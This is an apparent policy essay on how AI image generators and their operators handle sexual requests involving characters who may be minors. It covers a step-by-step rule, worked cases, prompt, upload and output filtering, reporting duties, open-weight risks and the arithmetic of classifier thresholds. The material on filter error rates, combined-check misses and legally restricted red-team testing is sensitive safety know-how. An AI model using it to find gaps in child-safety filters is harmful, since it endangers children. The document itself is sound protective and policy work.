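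2. If it is sexual and uses a real child's likeness, refuse it in every style.
3. If it is sexual and there is any sign that a character is under 18, refuse it.
4. Don't let a claimed adult age outweigh a childlike appearance.
5. If reasonable viewers could still take the character for a minor, refuse it.

An operator that bans all sexual content would refuse at the first step anyway, then use the other four steps to decide how seriously to treat the request.

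For the first step, an image is sexual if it shows sexual activity, or if its nudity, pose or framing seems intended to arouse. This includes suggestive pictures as well as explicit ones. An operator that defined "sexual" as "explicit" would let through suggestive pictures of children, which is presumably why Stability AI bans them separately.

Reviewers also have to keep a character's youthful looks from deciding the first question, whether the picture is sexual. A reviewer who sees a young face may find an ordinary swimsuit sexual when she wouldn't have noticed it on an older woman. It helps to imagine the same clothes, pose and framing with a character who is plainly forty. If that picture would be unremarkable, the original probably is too. This comparison isn't enough on its own, because a user who explains that an ordinary-looking scene is meant to arouse has made the request sexual.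 Nudity is also harder to judge this way. Adobe bans child nudity in some cases where it sees a high potential for abuse by others, and an operator can reasonably add a similar rule for generated pictures.

In the third step, a sign that a character is a minor can come from the source work, the prompt or the picture. A character who is 15 in the manga counts as a minor, and so does one described in the prompt as a ninth grader. The picture counts as a sign if the face and figure as a whole look like a child's compared with adults drawn in the same style. Large eyes or a slight build alone aren't enough.

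Sexual images need stricter rules when they are set in a school. ISEKAI ZERO doesn't allow secondary-school uniforms in sexual or suggestive content, whatever the character's stated age, and doesn't accept a high school renamed an academy. A school setting qualifies as adult only if its youngest students are at least 18, because a school whose final-year students are 18 also has students under 18. This will block some pictures of adults in costume, which seems acceptable because the artist can change the costume and a reviewer can't easily tell a costume from a uniform.

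Requests for an older version of a character who is a minor in the source work are harder to judge. JanitorAI allows this for fictional characters if the picture, the history and the setting all convincingly present an adult. But if a user can make any schoolgirl an adult by typing a sentence, her age in the source work hardly matters. An operator can reasonably accept an adult version that exists in the source work, such as a young heroine who has grown up by the novel's epilogue, and refuse sexual images of versions that exist only in the prompt. JanitorAI's approach would allow more fan art, but reviewers would have to assess a new backstory with every request.

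The last step is to define doubt. JanitorAI's October 2025 *Content Guidelines* treated "any doubt" about a character's age as a violation. Read literally, that would let one hesitant reviewer block almost any woman in anime. A better test is whether a meaningful share of ordinary viewers would take the character for a minor. The exact share needs testing, but it should be well below half because wrongly allowing a picture is worse than wrongly refusing one. An artist whose adult character is refused can draw her older, whereas a sexual picture of a character who looks 14 may be a crime in several of the countries where the company has customers.

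Since the rule is meant to block some pictures of adults, a refusal shouldn't automatically lead to punishment. ISEKAI ZERO permanently bans people for sexualizing underage characters, but when a character merely looks youthful, its moderators first advise the creator how to revise it. Similarly, under pixiv's *Notice of revision of Service Master Terms of Use* (2022), the company may delete offending items that look real from its shopping service and suspend the seller, but it usually hides drawn ones until the seller has corrected them.

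An image generator can do the same by refusing an ambiguous request with a neutral message, such as "We don't make sexual images of characters whose age is unclear", and keeping bans and reports for clear cases. It also needs a way to correct its mistakes. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions. Google lets users appeal account restrictions, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

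### Six cases

A user might ask for a manga about a volleyball team of 14-year-olds in which two of the players hold hands at the end. The generator should make it whatever the characters' ages, because nothing in it is sexual. JanitorAI would not allow these characters even in a wholesome story, because it is meant to be an adults-only service, but that reason doesn't apply to an image generator. ISEKAI ZERO would allow the story with a "SFW Only" tag, which blocks only sexual content. If the user later asks for a sexual picture of the two players and says they are now 20, the operator should refuse, because the comic has already established that they are 14.

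A woman of 45 uploads her photograph and asks for a big-headed chibi version to use on her company's website. The generator should make it, even though viewers who saw it without her name could easily take it for a child. A system that began by estimating age might well refuse, and the woman would not know why. A request for a sexual version would fail at the fifth step, even though she is 45, because the chibi style removes nearly everything that shows she is an adult.

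**A childlike character who is centuries old.** A user asks for a sexual picture of a vampire who looks about ten, and says the vampire is 600. The operator should refuse, because the rule governs the picture, and people who see it will see a child. This applies even if she really is 600 in her story and the operator has no better authority on her age there than her author. ISEKAI ZERO's guide rejects almost the same argument about a character's stated age, and its examples include goblins and a horned goddess whose faces looked like children's.

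The fourth step doesn't work in reverse. A 300-year-old elf who looks like a 35-year-old woman shows no sign of being a minor, so an operator that allows adult content can treat her as an adult. The childlike vampire can appear in any picture that isn't sexual.

Suppose a user wants a picture of the heroine of an office comedy in a swimsuit at the beach with her colleagues. She is 28, with the large eyes and small chin typical of the genre. People wear swimsuits at the beach, so the picture isn't sexual unless the pose or framing makes it so. The generator should make it without asking how old she looks. If the user asks for a version intended to arouse, her age in the source work counts in favor but isn't enough on its own. An operator that allows adult content should make that version only if viewers would clearly see a woman. If she looks 16, it should refuse and could suggest a more mature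 design.

The same beach scene deserves more caution if it is photorealistic. pixiv gave realistic pictures of minors in swimsuits as an example of images that may not seem sexual at first but can become so in context. An operator might therefore send a photorealistic picture of a young-looking person to a human reviewer even if it would allow the anime version.

**A teenager's photograph turned into a cartoon.** A father uploads a picture of his 15-year-old daughter and asks for a comic-book portrait. This is an ordinary use. In *Content policy clarification*, on Google's developer forum, Julie asked about a business that would turn children's photographs into superhero illustrations with their parents' consent. She had already made 24 test pictures of her own children without a refusal. The reply on Google's behalf was that such pictures generally comply with its policy if they are stylized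 and not sexual, but it included no formal approval.

The operator must refuse any request for a sexual version, whatever the style. This applies even if the user says the girl has since turned 18, because the picture shows her at 15. JanitorAI allows older versions of fictional characters but never of real minors, and it revised its page in June 2026 to make this clear.

The safest policy is to refuse sexual edits of any real person's photograph, since even the best software often can't tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19. SpaceXSI forbids such edits whatever the person's age, and Midjourney promises especially strict action against them. This policy would also refuse an adult who wants a sexual drawing of herself. An operator could make an exception for people who prove their age and consent, as Patreon does for photorealistic images, but it would have to check that the person in the photograph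 is the one who consented.

A woman is making a comic about the abuse she suffered as a child. She asks an image generator for a panel of a girl hiding in a wardrobe and another of the same girl, grown up, talking to a lawyer. Neither picture is sexual, so the comic's subject is no reason to refuse them. ISEKAI ZERO's guide distinguishes between stories that explore sexual violence and stories that facilitate it, and it may allow stories about survival and recovery with a warning. But elsewhere the guide tells creators not to simulate parental abuse or depict violence toward underage characters, which could rule out the panel of the girl in the wardrobe. A company can avoid this sort of conflict by testing its rules on a few difficult cases before publishing the rules.

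If the artist asks for a panel that shows the abuse in a sexual way, the operator should refuse, even though the finished book might have great value. Adobe's definition of forbidden material covers only work that "lacks literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". An exception for work with such value makes sense for a company that stores finished work and can look at the whole book, but a generator's operator can't be sure that the book exists.

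### Objections to judging by appearance

The most common complaint is that a rule about how old someone looks is too vague to follow. Artists can't know in advance whether a reviewer will see a woman or a girl, so cautious artists may stop drawing anything that could cause trouble. In 2022, pixiv said it didn't want enforcement to restrict creators' expression excessively, and it set up its two categories of shop items to make its standards clearer.

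Two years later, pixiv had trouble even with a rule that doesn't involve age. On April 10, 2024, it removed the words about sexual content from its ban on photorealistic images. Artists asked whether they could still post hyperrealistic paintings, and five days later pixiv had to explain that it wasn't banning any art style. It refused to publish its exact criteria because it feared people would test the limits.

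That fear is reasonable, but a company can publish its principles and some examples without revealing how its software works. Patreon lists typical features of drawings, such as flat color, and of hyperrealistic images, such as visible skin pores, with a sample of each. ISEKAI ZERO's examples of rejected characters are even more useful because each comes with a reason. One has a mature body in some images, but moderators rejected her because her face consistently looked like a child's. An artist can learn more from that example than from a longer definition. Decisions about some borderline drawings will remain unpredictable, which matters less when the result is a refused picture than when it is a criminal charge or a permanent ban. This is another reason to punish only clear violations.

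Another objection is that the rule insults adults who look young, such as a short woman who wants a picture of herself kissing her husband. The first step prevents most refusals of this kind, because the rule doesn't consider age for holiday pictures, portraits and avatars. Operators can prevent more by never treating short stature alone as a sign that a character is a minor. A short woman usually has an adult's face and proportions, which a competent artist can draw.

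JanitorAI and ISEKAI ZERO go further and treat characters with a child's mind as minors, whatever their age. This closes a loophole in text, where a writer can describe a character's thoughts. In a picture generator, the rule would be difficult to apply and could be hurtful, because a woman with an intellectual disability is still an adult. A character's ability to consent is important, but it belongs in a separate rule.

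Even with these limits, an operator that allows adult content will refuse some sexual drawings of characters whom their artists sincerely meant as adults. It can't avoid this if it also refuses characters who look like children, because a character meant as an adult can look like a child. The operator should say so in its published rule, so that an artist whose request is refused knows that the company is uncertain about the drawing and isn't accusing her of anything.

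Some artists and fans also object that the rule imposes a foreign reading on a Japanese style. If the operator counts newcomers' judgments as well as fans', people who don't understand the style can in effect veto a picture made for fans.

This criticism is fair for sexual images, where the rule does favor the more cautious viewer. But the caution isn't simply Western, since South Korea has a large comics industry and a stricter law than many European countries. People also share the pictures, so a generator's operator can't assume that only fans will see them. A Japanese service with mostly Japanese users could reasonably give more weight to experienced viewers' judgments.

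Under the first step, a picture that isn't sexual can't be blocked because its characters look young. This protects the style even from a reviewer who has never watched anime and may think that every character in it looks 12. A policy that screened for youthful faces first would impose that outsider's reading, because it would treat the ordinary conventions of manga as evidence of wrongdoing.

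## Applying the rule from training data to finished image

Suppose a webcomic artist asks an image generator for a suggestive anime picture of Hana, a 27-year-old nurse from the comic. The operator allows sexual content about adults, so it has to decide whether the picture is sexual, whether anything suggests that Hana is a minor, and whether viewers could take her for one. It needs the prompt to see what the artist asked for, including Hana's age, and the finished picture to see how old she looks.

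| Stage | What the operator can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model is likely to be able to draw | Anything about this artist or request |
| Prompt and conversation | That the artist wants a suggestive picture and describes Hana as 27 | How old Hana will look |
| Uploaded picture | Whether the character seems to come from a photograph of a real person | That person's exact age |
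| Finished image | Whether the picture is suggestive and how old Hana looks | Her age in the comic, and whether the drawing began as a photograph |
| Account history | Whether reviewers have confirmed earlier violations | Whether this request breaks the rule |
| Human review | How all of this evidence fits together | Hana's apparent age, if viewers disagree about it |

A sign at any stage that Hana is a minor should count, even if evidence from another stage suggests she is an adult. This will cause more wrongful refusals than a single check would. But the operator looks for these signs only when a request or picture is sexual, so the extra refusals don't affect ordinary anime.

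### Choosing the training data

The developer chooses the training data before the artist types anything. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, agreed to the Safety by Design principles, according to Thorn (2024), which wrote them with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The principles ask companies to plan for misuse when they build, release and maintain a model, instead of adding safeguards after harm has occurred. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a more detailed protocol for developers and the sites that host models, which it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

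A model may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults. To reduce this risk, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that developers of open-source models make their best efforts to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Software that makes people look younger should not be trained on any adult sexual content.

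A developer can keep children and sexual content separate by removing one or the other from the training data. For a general anime generator, removing the sexual content is usually better, because the model can still draw school stories and birthday cards and the developer doesn't have to judge the ages of millions of drawn characters. Sexual content is also easier for software to detect than age. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reports that its software detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy and that its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate.

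A service that wants to offer adult content can't do that and has to remove images of children from its training data instead. But a collection of sexual anime drawings of adults will include many characters whose age is unclear. Filtering out children also gives limited protection if the developer keeps control of the model and none if people can download it, as Creţu and colleagues concluded.

Companies' practices vary a good deal. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects reports from the companies that had signed up. Metaphysic says it uses software to separate sexual content from depictions of children and has people review every item. This is easier for Metaphysic than for most developers because it gets its data from studios that have the consent of the people shown. Mistral AI says it removes all nudity from its image data, but its own models don't generate pictures.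 Google and OpenAI describe removing CSAM and other harmful material, which is less than full separation. Stability AI promised in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to separate the two kinds of content.

These are the companies' own accounts, and Thorn didn't audit them. Some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity. A general filter for adult content may miss some abuse images, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), so a developer that removes nudity still needs tools made to detect CSAM.

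### Reading the prompt and the conversation

A prompt is most useful as evidence of the user's intent. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a 14-year-old, the request breaks the rule even if the model would have drawn a woman of 30. The operator should refuse before generating anything, which also means no picture exists for anyone to store, review or leak.

The rest of the conversation can change the meaning of a prompt. If the artist asked an hour earlier for a picture of Hana's first day at high school, the operator needs to know whether that was a flashback or whether Hana is still a student. If the artist asked for a picture of Hana's tenth anniversary at the hospital, the stated age becomes more believable. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Civitai says its software considers a user's previous prompts for this reason.

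A prompt check has to work in every language the service accepts. Thorn advises companies not to offer a service in languages where they can't protect users. For an anime generator, this means at least testing the check in Japanese, since many users will name characters, school years and story titles in that language.

Nobody can tell from the prompt how Hana will look. The artist typed "27", but the model generates a face and body that may look much younger. Some models can also produce sexual images of minors when nobody has asked for them, which Thorn lists separately in its scheme for assessing models. An operator that checked only prompts would miss all of these images.

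### Handling uploaded photographs

Now suppose the artist uploads a photograph and asks the generator to base Hana on it. This request is more serious because a mistake by the operator could harm a real person. If that person is close to 18, the operator can't determine her age from the photograph. The artist may have used a picture of herself, a friend or a stranger's teenage daughter.

The operator can first check the upload against known abuse images by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files that work like fingerprints. Google used this method to find more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users had uploaded to its generative AI products in 2024. Matching can identify only images that investigators or companies have already recorded, so OpenAI also uses software that looks for new ones.

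Neither tool helps much with an innocent photograph, such as one of a girl on a beach, which is what someone who wanted to sexualize a classmate would probably upload. So the operator also needs to consider what the user wants done with the picture. OpenAI reports that it uses software to predict whether an image shows a minor, and that it limits how such images can be edited. Civitai's hosted generator avoids the problem by not accepting uploads. That is the safest choice, but it also rules out anime-style family portraits and uploads of artists' own sketches.

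If an operator accepts photographs, it should record that a drawing came from one and keep that record as long as it keeps the drawing. Otherwise, a portrait of a real girl could later look like a picture of an invented character. The strict rule for real people should apply to every later edit, however little the drawing still resembles the photograph.

### Checking the finished picture

Once the model has drawn Hana, the operator can see what viewers would see. The operator should first check whether the picture is sexual and, only if it is, check how old she looks.

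This check should run before the artist receives the picture. Meta says it screens its hosted models' responses this way. When Portnoff and Simpson wrote their report, neither Mistral nor Invoke, which makes image-generation software, checked finished images for abuse material. Invoke relied mainly on monitoring prompts, so it could have missed a sexual picture produced by an innocent-looking request.

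The software that checks the finished image also needs the prompt, the earlier conversation and the record of any upload, because the image alone isn't enough evidence of a character's age. A drawing of a woman who looks 30 could show a character who is 15 in the source work, with no sign of this in the picture. An operator that buys its prompt check and image check from different companies has to make sure that this information passes between them.

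### Account history and human review

An account's history can help the operator decide how to respond. Someone with three confirmed attempts to sexualize children deserves less patience than an artist who has used the service for years without trouble. But the operator shouldn't use that history to classify a harmless picture as sexual or an adult character as a minor.

An account's history should also include only violations that a person has confirmed. Hana's creator draws all her characters in a youthful style, so the software may repeatedly refuse her requests by mistake. If the operator counts every automatic refusal against her, her account will soon look suspicious.

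Human reviewers can weigh evidence that software handles badly, such as whether a flashback explains a school uniform, but they still need a written rule. Civitai says it has struggled to set consistent guidelines for anime-style children, particularly for telling innocent pictures from exploitative ones. It sends the hard cases to senior moderators and refines its criteria in team meetings. That is sensible, especially if the team records each decision so that the next reviewer can follow it.

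Reviewers can't look at everything, and an inaccurate filter wastes much of their time. Civitai says its checks on finished images are 75% to 80% accurate. Suppose such a check correctly classifies 80% of harmful images and 80% of harmless ones, and one image in a thousand breaks the rule. Out of 100,000 images, it would send reviewers 80 real violations and almost 20,000 false alarms. These proportions are invented, but they show why a flag alone isn't a good reason to ban someone or report them to the authorities.

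### Responses other than a flat refusal

If Hana's picture fails the last check because she looks 16, the operator doesn't have to refuse the artist's request, since the artist plainly asked for an adult. The generator could redraw Hana with a longer lower face, a smaller head for her body and some lines around her eyes, then check the new picture in the same way. It is better to prompt the model for clearly adult features whenever a request for adult content is allowed, because it will then draw fewer characters who look like minors.

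The operator should tell the artist about the change. She may have spent months on Hana's design, and if no one tells her, she may wonder why the character looks different on every page. If the new version also looks too young, the operator should refuse instead of generating more versions until one happens to pass.

**A non-sexual version** may suit an artist who won't change the design. The generator could draw Hana in the same room and clothes, talking on the phone, without the suggestive pose. This is also a reasonable first response to a vague prompt. Someone who asks for a "cute beach picture" of a young-looking office worker probably wants a holiday scene, and the generator can draw one.

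An operator should ask the user a question only when the answer could change the decision, because too many questions annoy people. If a user asks for a character called Yuki and the name fits both a schoolgirl and a 30-year-old detective, the operator can ask which series she comes from and look her up. Asking whether she is an adult gains very little, since it would only produce another stated age.

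When the operator does refuse, a neutral message saying that the character's age is unclear lets Hana's creator know what to change. If the message says only "This request violates our policies", she won't know what to change and might think someone has accused her of something much worse. The reason doesn't need to include a score or explain how the software reached its answer.

None of these alternatives is appropriate when the request seeks sexual content about a minor. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a 15-year-old, the operator shouldn't offer to draw her at 25. That would treat her age as a detail to correct, and the user would still get a sexual picture of the character they asked for. The operator shouldn't offer a non-sexual version of the scene either, because the user has already made clear why they want the picture. The operator should plainly refuse, and a user who mistyped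 the age can appeal.

Some companies add a warning or a link to a service for people worried about their own behavior. Meta gives users hotline details, and Invoke directs some users to the Redirection Program website. Thorn recommends such messages but expects only an incremental benefit.

Civitai reports that it showed 1,691,460 of these messages and detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules. The first number is exactly five times the second, so it may be an estimate. It measures how often people saw a message, not whether the message changed what they did. Civitai also says it shows the messages before it has fully established what a user wants. An anime service that copied this could end up warning Hana's creator about child abuse. It would do better to keep the warning for clear cases and use a neutral message for characters whose age is uncertain.

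### When to report a user

American providers must legally report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), they must do so as soon as reasonably possible once they have "actual knowledge" of the relevant facts. They may also report signs that someone is planning such a crime but don't have to, according to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*.

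A provider that knowingly fails to file a required report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* adds that the law doesn't require providers to search for this material, but that they must preserve what they report for a year. Not every developer counts as a provider, so Thorn advises companies to ask a lawyer whether the duty applies to them.

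Whether drawings must be reported is less clear. An earlier reporting law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, named section 1466A, which covers obscene drawings and cartoons, but the current list of crimes that trigger a report doesn't include that section. The duty to report mainly concerns what federal law calls child pornography, which covers images of real children, computer images indistinguishable from them, and altered images of an identifiable child.

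A photorealistic generated image can therefore trigger the duty to report, and a sexual drawing that recognizably shows a real child most likely can too. An obvious drawing of an invented child generally doesn't, even if making or sending it is a crime. An operator may still want to report such a drawing, but it should first check that privacy law allows it to hand over the user's messages. The best reason to report is evidence that a real child is in danger, such as the user also describing being alone with a niece.

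Companies report at different points. Invoke says it detected 3,302 prompts that broke its rules and sent NCMEC 3,302 reports. Civitai detected a hundred times as many prompts but sent only 191 reports, one for each generated image it identified as abuse material. Invoke may notice a dangerous person sooner, since a prompt can reveal a threat even if no picture results. But it says its filter errs on the side of flagging harmless prompts, so unless its staff removed the mistakes first, some of the reports may have been about innocent users.

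For anime, Civitai's practice of having a person confirm the violation is much safer. A character's unclear age should never be enough for a report. If she could be 17 or 22, NCMEC's analysts can't find out which, because she isn't a real person.

Reports are more useful when they explain how an image was made. Thorn recommends that companies use NCMEC's label for files made with generative AI. It also wants reports to distinguish images that AI created from those it altered and those it didn't touch. OpenAI has called for companies to include the prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches 'Child Safety Blueprint' Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. A prompt can quickly show analysts that a picture began as a photograph of a particular child, or that it shows an invented elf.

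In the Anderegg case, for example, Meta told NCMEC that an image appeared to be computer-generated, and the related messages described how the sender had made his pictures with Stable Diffusion, according to the opinion reproduced by Law.co. Investigators therefore had reason to doubt from the start that the boy in the picture existed, although they still had to consider the real boy who had received it.

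### Appeals and the welfare of reviewers

Thorn recommends an accessible appeals process because automatic checks make mistakes. If Hana's creator appeals, someone who didn't make the first decision should review the case. She should be able to submit earlier pages of the comic, which may show that Hana is a nurse and that readers have always seen her as a grown woman. The pages can correct the mistake if a reviewer took a hospital uniform for a school one, but they can't outweigh a face that most viewers would take for a child's.

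The operator should keep the disputed picture blocked until it decides the appeal. A wrongly refused artist loses some time, whereas the operator can't take back a picture once she has downloaded it. Appeals about bans need faster answers, because a banned user may be unable to reach years of work while waiting.

Reviewers also need protection. Thorn warns that exposure to abuse material can cause lasting trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and recommends regular support and proper training. It also asks companies to check that outside contractors provide the same care. Without that check, a company could send its most upsetting work to outside reviewers without knowing whether they are protected.

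Companies can also reduce how much their staff have to see. Mistral's software removes all nudity from its image data without sorting it further, partly to spare its employees. OpenAI, by contrast, says people review every flagged image and video, even those that match known abuse material, to reduce the burden on law enforcement. That should give the police better reports, but it also exposes OpenAI's reviewers to more of the worst material.

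An anime service should keep drawings and photographs in separate queues, so that a reviewer judging the ages of drawn characters doesn't unexpectedly see a photograph of a real child being abused. Blurring pictures until the reviewer chooses to see them also helps. This works well for deciding whether a picture is sexual, but the reviewer will usually need to see the face clearly to judge a character's age.

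### When people can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model at home. Hana's creator could then draw her comic without an internet connection, and the developer would never see her prompts, photographs or pictures. It couldn't ask her a question, suspend her account or send a hard case to a reviewer. The training data would be the only stage in the table that the developer controlled, and it would have made those choices already.

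Invoke offers a hosted service and a free version that people run themselves. It collects no data from the free version, so its figures on forbidden prompts come only from the hosted service and can't show whether people misuse the free version more or less than the hosted one. In the Anderegg case, the police learned of the pictures only because Meta reported the ones he allegedly sent through Instagram, and perhaps nobody would have known about them if they had all stayed on his laptop.

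Developers therefore have to do more before they release a model. Thorn recommends assessing whether the model can produce sexual images of minors and fixing it if it can. If the developer can't fix it, Thorn advises offering it only as a hosted service, where checks on prompts and pictures still work. Thorn also wants developers to publish a description of each model that covers its training data, any built-in filters and what it can produce. These descriptions help honest businesses choose a model, but they don't restrain anyone who has already downloaded one.

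Websites that host other people's models can take some responsibility. Civitai removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce sexual images of minors or other exploitative material, and it restored 15 after changes. It keeps certain other models on its own servers so that its filters apply. But it hadn't begun testing new models before publishing them, so it often depended on users to report problems. By then, other people could already have copies.

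Publishing a model's weights lets artists keep unfinished work private and adapt the model to their own drawing style, and it saves small studios a monthly bill. Invoke says its open-source version gets far more testing than is normal in its field. A model that can't draw sexual content offers the same benefits, so a developer that wants to release an anime model should start with that kind. It should keep a model that can draw adult content on its own servers, because it can correct a hosted service within a day but can't recall a file that thousands of people have saved.

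A business that builds a service on someone else's model also has to find out which safeguards came with it. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Mistral gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs and hadn't confirmed what that company had done to limit its models' ability to produce abuse material. A small anime service that downloads a model and sells access to it is the operator, so it has to add its own checks on prompts, uploads and finished pictures, and find people to review the cases its software can't resolve.

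## Setting thresholds and testing the system

An operator that checks age must choose a threshold, the score at which the system refuses an image. A stricter threshold catches more forbidden images but also refuses more drawings of adults. The size of both effects depends on what people ask for and which other checks the operator runs.

### A worked example with a million requests

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an anime service receives 1,000,000 requests. Of these, 20,000 are sexual, and 1,000 of the sexual requests involve characters who read as minors. The other 980,000 aren't sexual, but 392,000 of them involve minors because much anime is about school. For simplicity, every character counts as either a minor or an adult, and "minor" includes any character of unclear age whom the written rule treats as a minor.

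The age check flags 90% of minors and 30% of adults. The sexual-content check flags 95% of sexual images and 1% of others. We assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one check doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely.

If the service uses only the age check, it misses 10% of the 1,000 forbidden images, which is 100. It also refuses most harmless pictures of minors and many harmless pictures of adults:

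0.90 × 392,000 + 0.30 × 588,000 = 352,800 + 176,400 = 529,200

That is more than half of the ordinary pictures people asked for.

Now suppose the service runs the sexual-content check first and checks age only in the images it flags. The system refuses an image only if both checks flag it:

- Forbidden images caught: 0.95 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 855, so it misses 145.
- Harmless images refused: 0.01 × 529,200 = 5,292.
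- Sexual images of adults refused: 0.95 × 0.30 × 19,000 = 5,415.

The service could also drop the age check and refuse everything flagged as sexual. It would then miss 5% of the forbidden images, or 50, and would refuse 0.01 × 980,000 = 9,800 harmless images and 0.95 × 19,000 = 18,050 sexual images of adults.

| System | Forbidden images missed | Harmless images refused | Sexual images of adults refused |
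|---|---|---|---|
| Age check alone | 100 | 529,200 | 5,700 |
| Sexual-content check, then age check | 145 | 5,292 | 5,415 |
| Ban on everything flagged as sexual | 50 | 9,800 | 18,050 |

The two-step system misses 45 more forbidden images than the age check alone, because an image gets through if either check fails to flag it. But it refuses 99% fewer harmless pictures. An operator that went back to the age check alone would refuse about 11,600 more harmless pictures for each extra forbidden one it caught. If 145 missed cases are too many, the operator could reduce them by banning sexual content, which would refuse far fewer harmless pictures for each extra forbidden one caught.

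The results depend heavily on how often the sexual-content check flags an ordinary picture. If it flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, the two-step system would refuse 26,460 harmless images and the ban would refuse 49,000, but neither would catch any more forbidden ones. Ordinary requests outnumber sexual ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so even a small error rate on them causes many refusals.

### Why a ban on sexual content seldom depends on age

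A service that bans all sexual content refuses all 28,800 images that its sexual-content check flags, regardless of the characters' apparent ages. The two-step system must judge the characters' ages in each of those images before releasing or refusing it.

Under a ban, a character's age matters only if the operator is considering closing an account or reporting a user. An unclear age justifies neither, so the operator can refuse the picture without deciding how old the character is.

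The ban's 18,050 refusals of adult images don't count as wrongful, because the service's own rule forbids those images. That leaves 9,800 wrongful refusals, compared with 10,707 for the two-step system. An auditor who looked only at these totals would think the ban slightly more accurate, although it refuses more than three times as many sexual images of adults. Auditors should compare services with different rules by the kinds of image they refuse as well as by their wrongful refusals.

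### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the operator of the two-step system makes the age check stricter, so that it flags 98% of minors and 60% of adults.

| Age check flags | Forbidden images missed | Harmless images refused | Sexual images of adults refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of minors, 30% of adults | 145 | 5,292 | 5,415 |
| 98% of minors, 60% of adults | 69 | 7,370 | 10,830 |
| Everyone | 50 | 9,800 | 18,050 |

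An age check that flags every character has the same effect as a ban on sexual content. The sexual-content check fails to pass 50 images on to the age check, so no age threshold can bring the misses below 50. An operator can only reduce them further by improving the sexual-content check.

Each step toward strictness also costs more than the last. The move from 30% to 60% of adults adds about 99 wrongful refusals for each extra forbidden image caught. The move from there to a full ban adds about 508 refused images for each one. If the operator decides that one missed case is as bad as *w* wrongful refusals, it can look for the threshold that makes this total smallest:

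total cost = *w* × missed cases + wrongful refusals

With these numbers, and counting refused adult images as a loss throughout, an operator with *w* below 99 would keep the looser setting. One with *w* between 99 and 508 would choose the stricter setting, and one with a higher *w* would ban sexual content. People will disagree about *w*, but writing it down at least makes them argue about the right thing. The operator should refuse to make sexual images from a real child's photograph, whatever the value of *w*.

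Kireev and colleagues tested Amazon's face-analysis service, which gives an age range for each face. They first flagged a picture if the bottom of any range was below 18, then tried using the middle of the range instead. The share of pictures with children that were flagged fell from 64.1% to 61.0%, while the false alarm rate fell from 5.1% to 2.5%. On their dataset, that meant about 52 more missed pictures and 215 fewer false alarms, or roughly four false alarms avoided for each additional miss. If pictures of children had been a tenth as common, the same change would have avoided about 40 false alarms for each additional miss. An operator therefore can't copy a threshold from a service with a different mix of requests.

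The written rule forbids a sexual image if a meaningful share of ordinary viewers would take the character for a minor, so the operator also has to put a number on that share to define what the age check should detect. No study supplies one. One viewer in five seems a reasonable starting point, because it is well below half but high enough that a few eccentric answers in a panel of 50 won't reach it.

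This share needs as much scrutiny as the software's threshold. If an operator raises it from 20% to 40%, some images that used to count as missed cases become permitted, so the operator will report better results without catching any more images.

### When the checks make mistakes on the same images

In practice, the errors probably won't be independent. A bath scene in a family comedy may show bare shoulders and a small child, so both checks might flag it even though nothing in it is sexual. The two-step system could refuse no harmless images if the checks never both flagged the same one, or as many as 9,800 if the age check flagged every image that the sexual-content check wrongly flagged.

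The number of missed cases changes less. The system misses 100 forbidden images if the 50 that the sexual-content check misses are all among the 100 that the age check would miss, and 150 if the two groups don't overlap. Overlap helps here because an image that both checks miss counts only once.

When either of two checks can trigger a refusal, the system misses more minors if both checks tend to fail on the same characters. An operator that looks for signs of age in both the prompt and the picture misses a minor only if both checks fail. If each check misses 10% of minors independently, together they miss 1%, or 10 in 1,000. If both miss the same characters, they miss 100 in 1,000, the same number as one check alone.

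Kireev and colleagues' caption check and Amazon's face analysis, which found 45.9% and 64.1% of the pictures with children, show a milder version of this problem. If their misses had been independent, the two together should have found:

1 − (1 − 0.459) × (1 − 0.641) = 80.6%

Together, the two checks had a detection rate of only 75.3%, lower than expected if their misses were independent. This may be because a child in the background is both hard to see and unlikely to be mentioned in the caption. The false alarms hardly overlapped, however, and their combined rate was 8.2%, as expected if they were independent. The second check therefore added all the expected false alarms but only about two-thirds of the expected improvement in detection.

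### Legal limits on testing

The most direct way to measure missed cases would be to ask a generator for forbidden images and count how many it makes. A tester who did this might commit a crime, even if they meant to make the system safer and deleted every picture.

Britain has started to create an exception. In November 2025, Lord Hanson of Flint, speaking for the Home Office, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for illegal images made during their work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). In a policy paper on the same proposal, the UK government argued that developers need continuous testing to know when their safeguards fail.

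The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the Act, which took effect on June 29, allows ministers to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. The testing may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. An ordinary anime generator could therefore qualify for testing. Drawings are covered too, because the listed offenses include possessing a prohibited image of a child.

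But section 111 gives a tester a defense only once ministers have made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorized that tester. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions, make breaking those conditions an offense punishable by a fine, and withdraw an authorization. AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorized testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A company should have the regulations and its own written authorization before it makes any test images.

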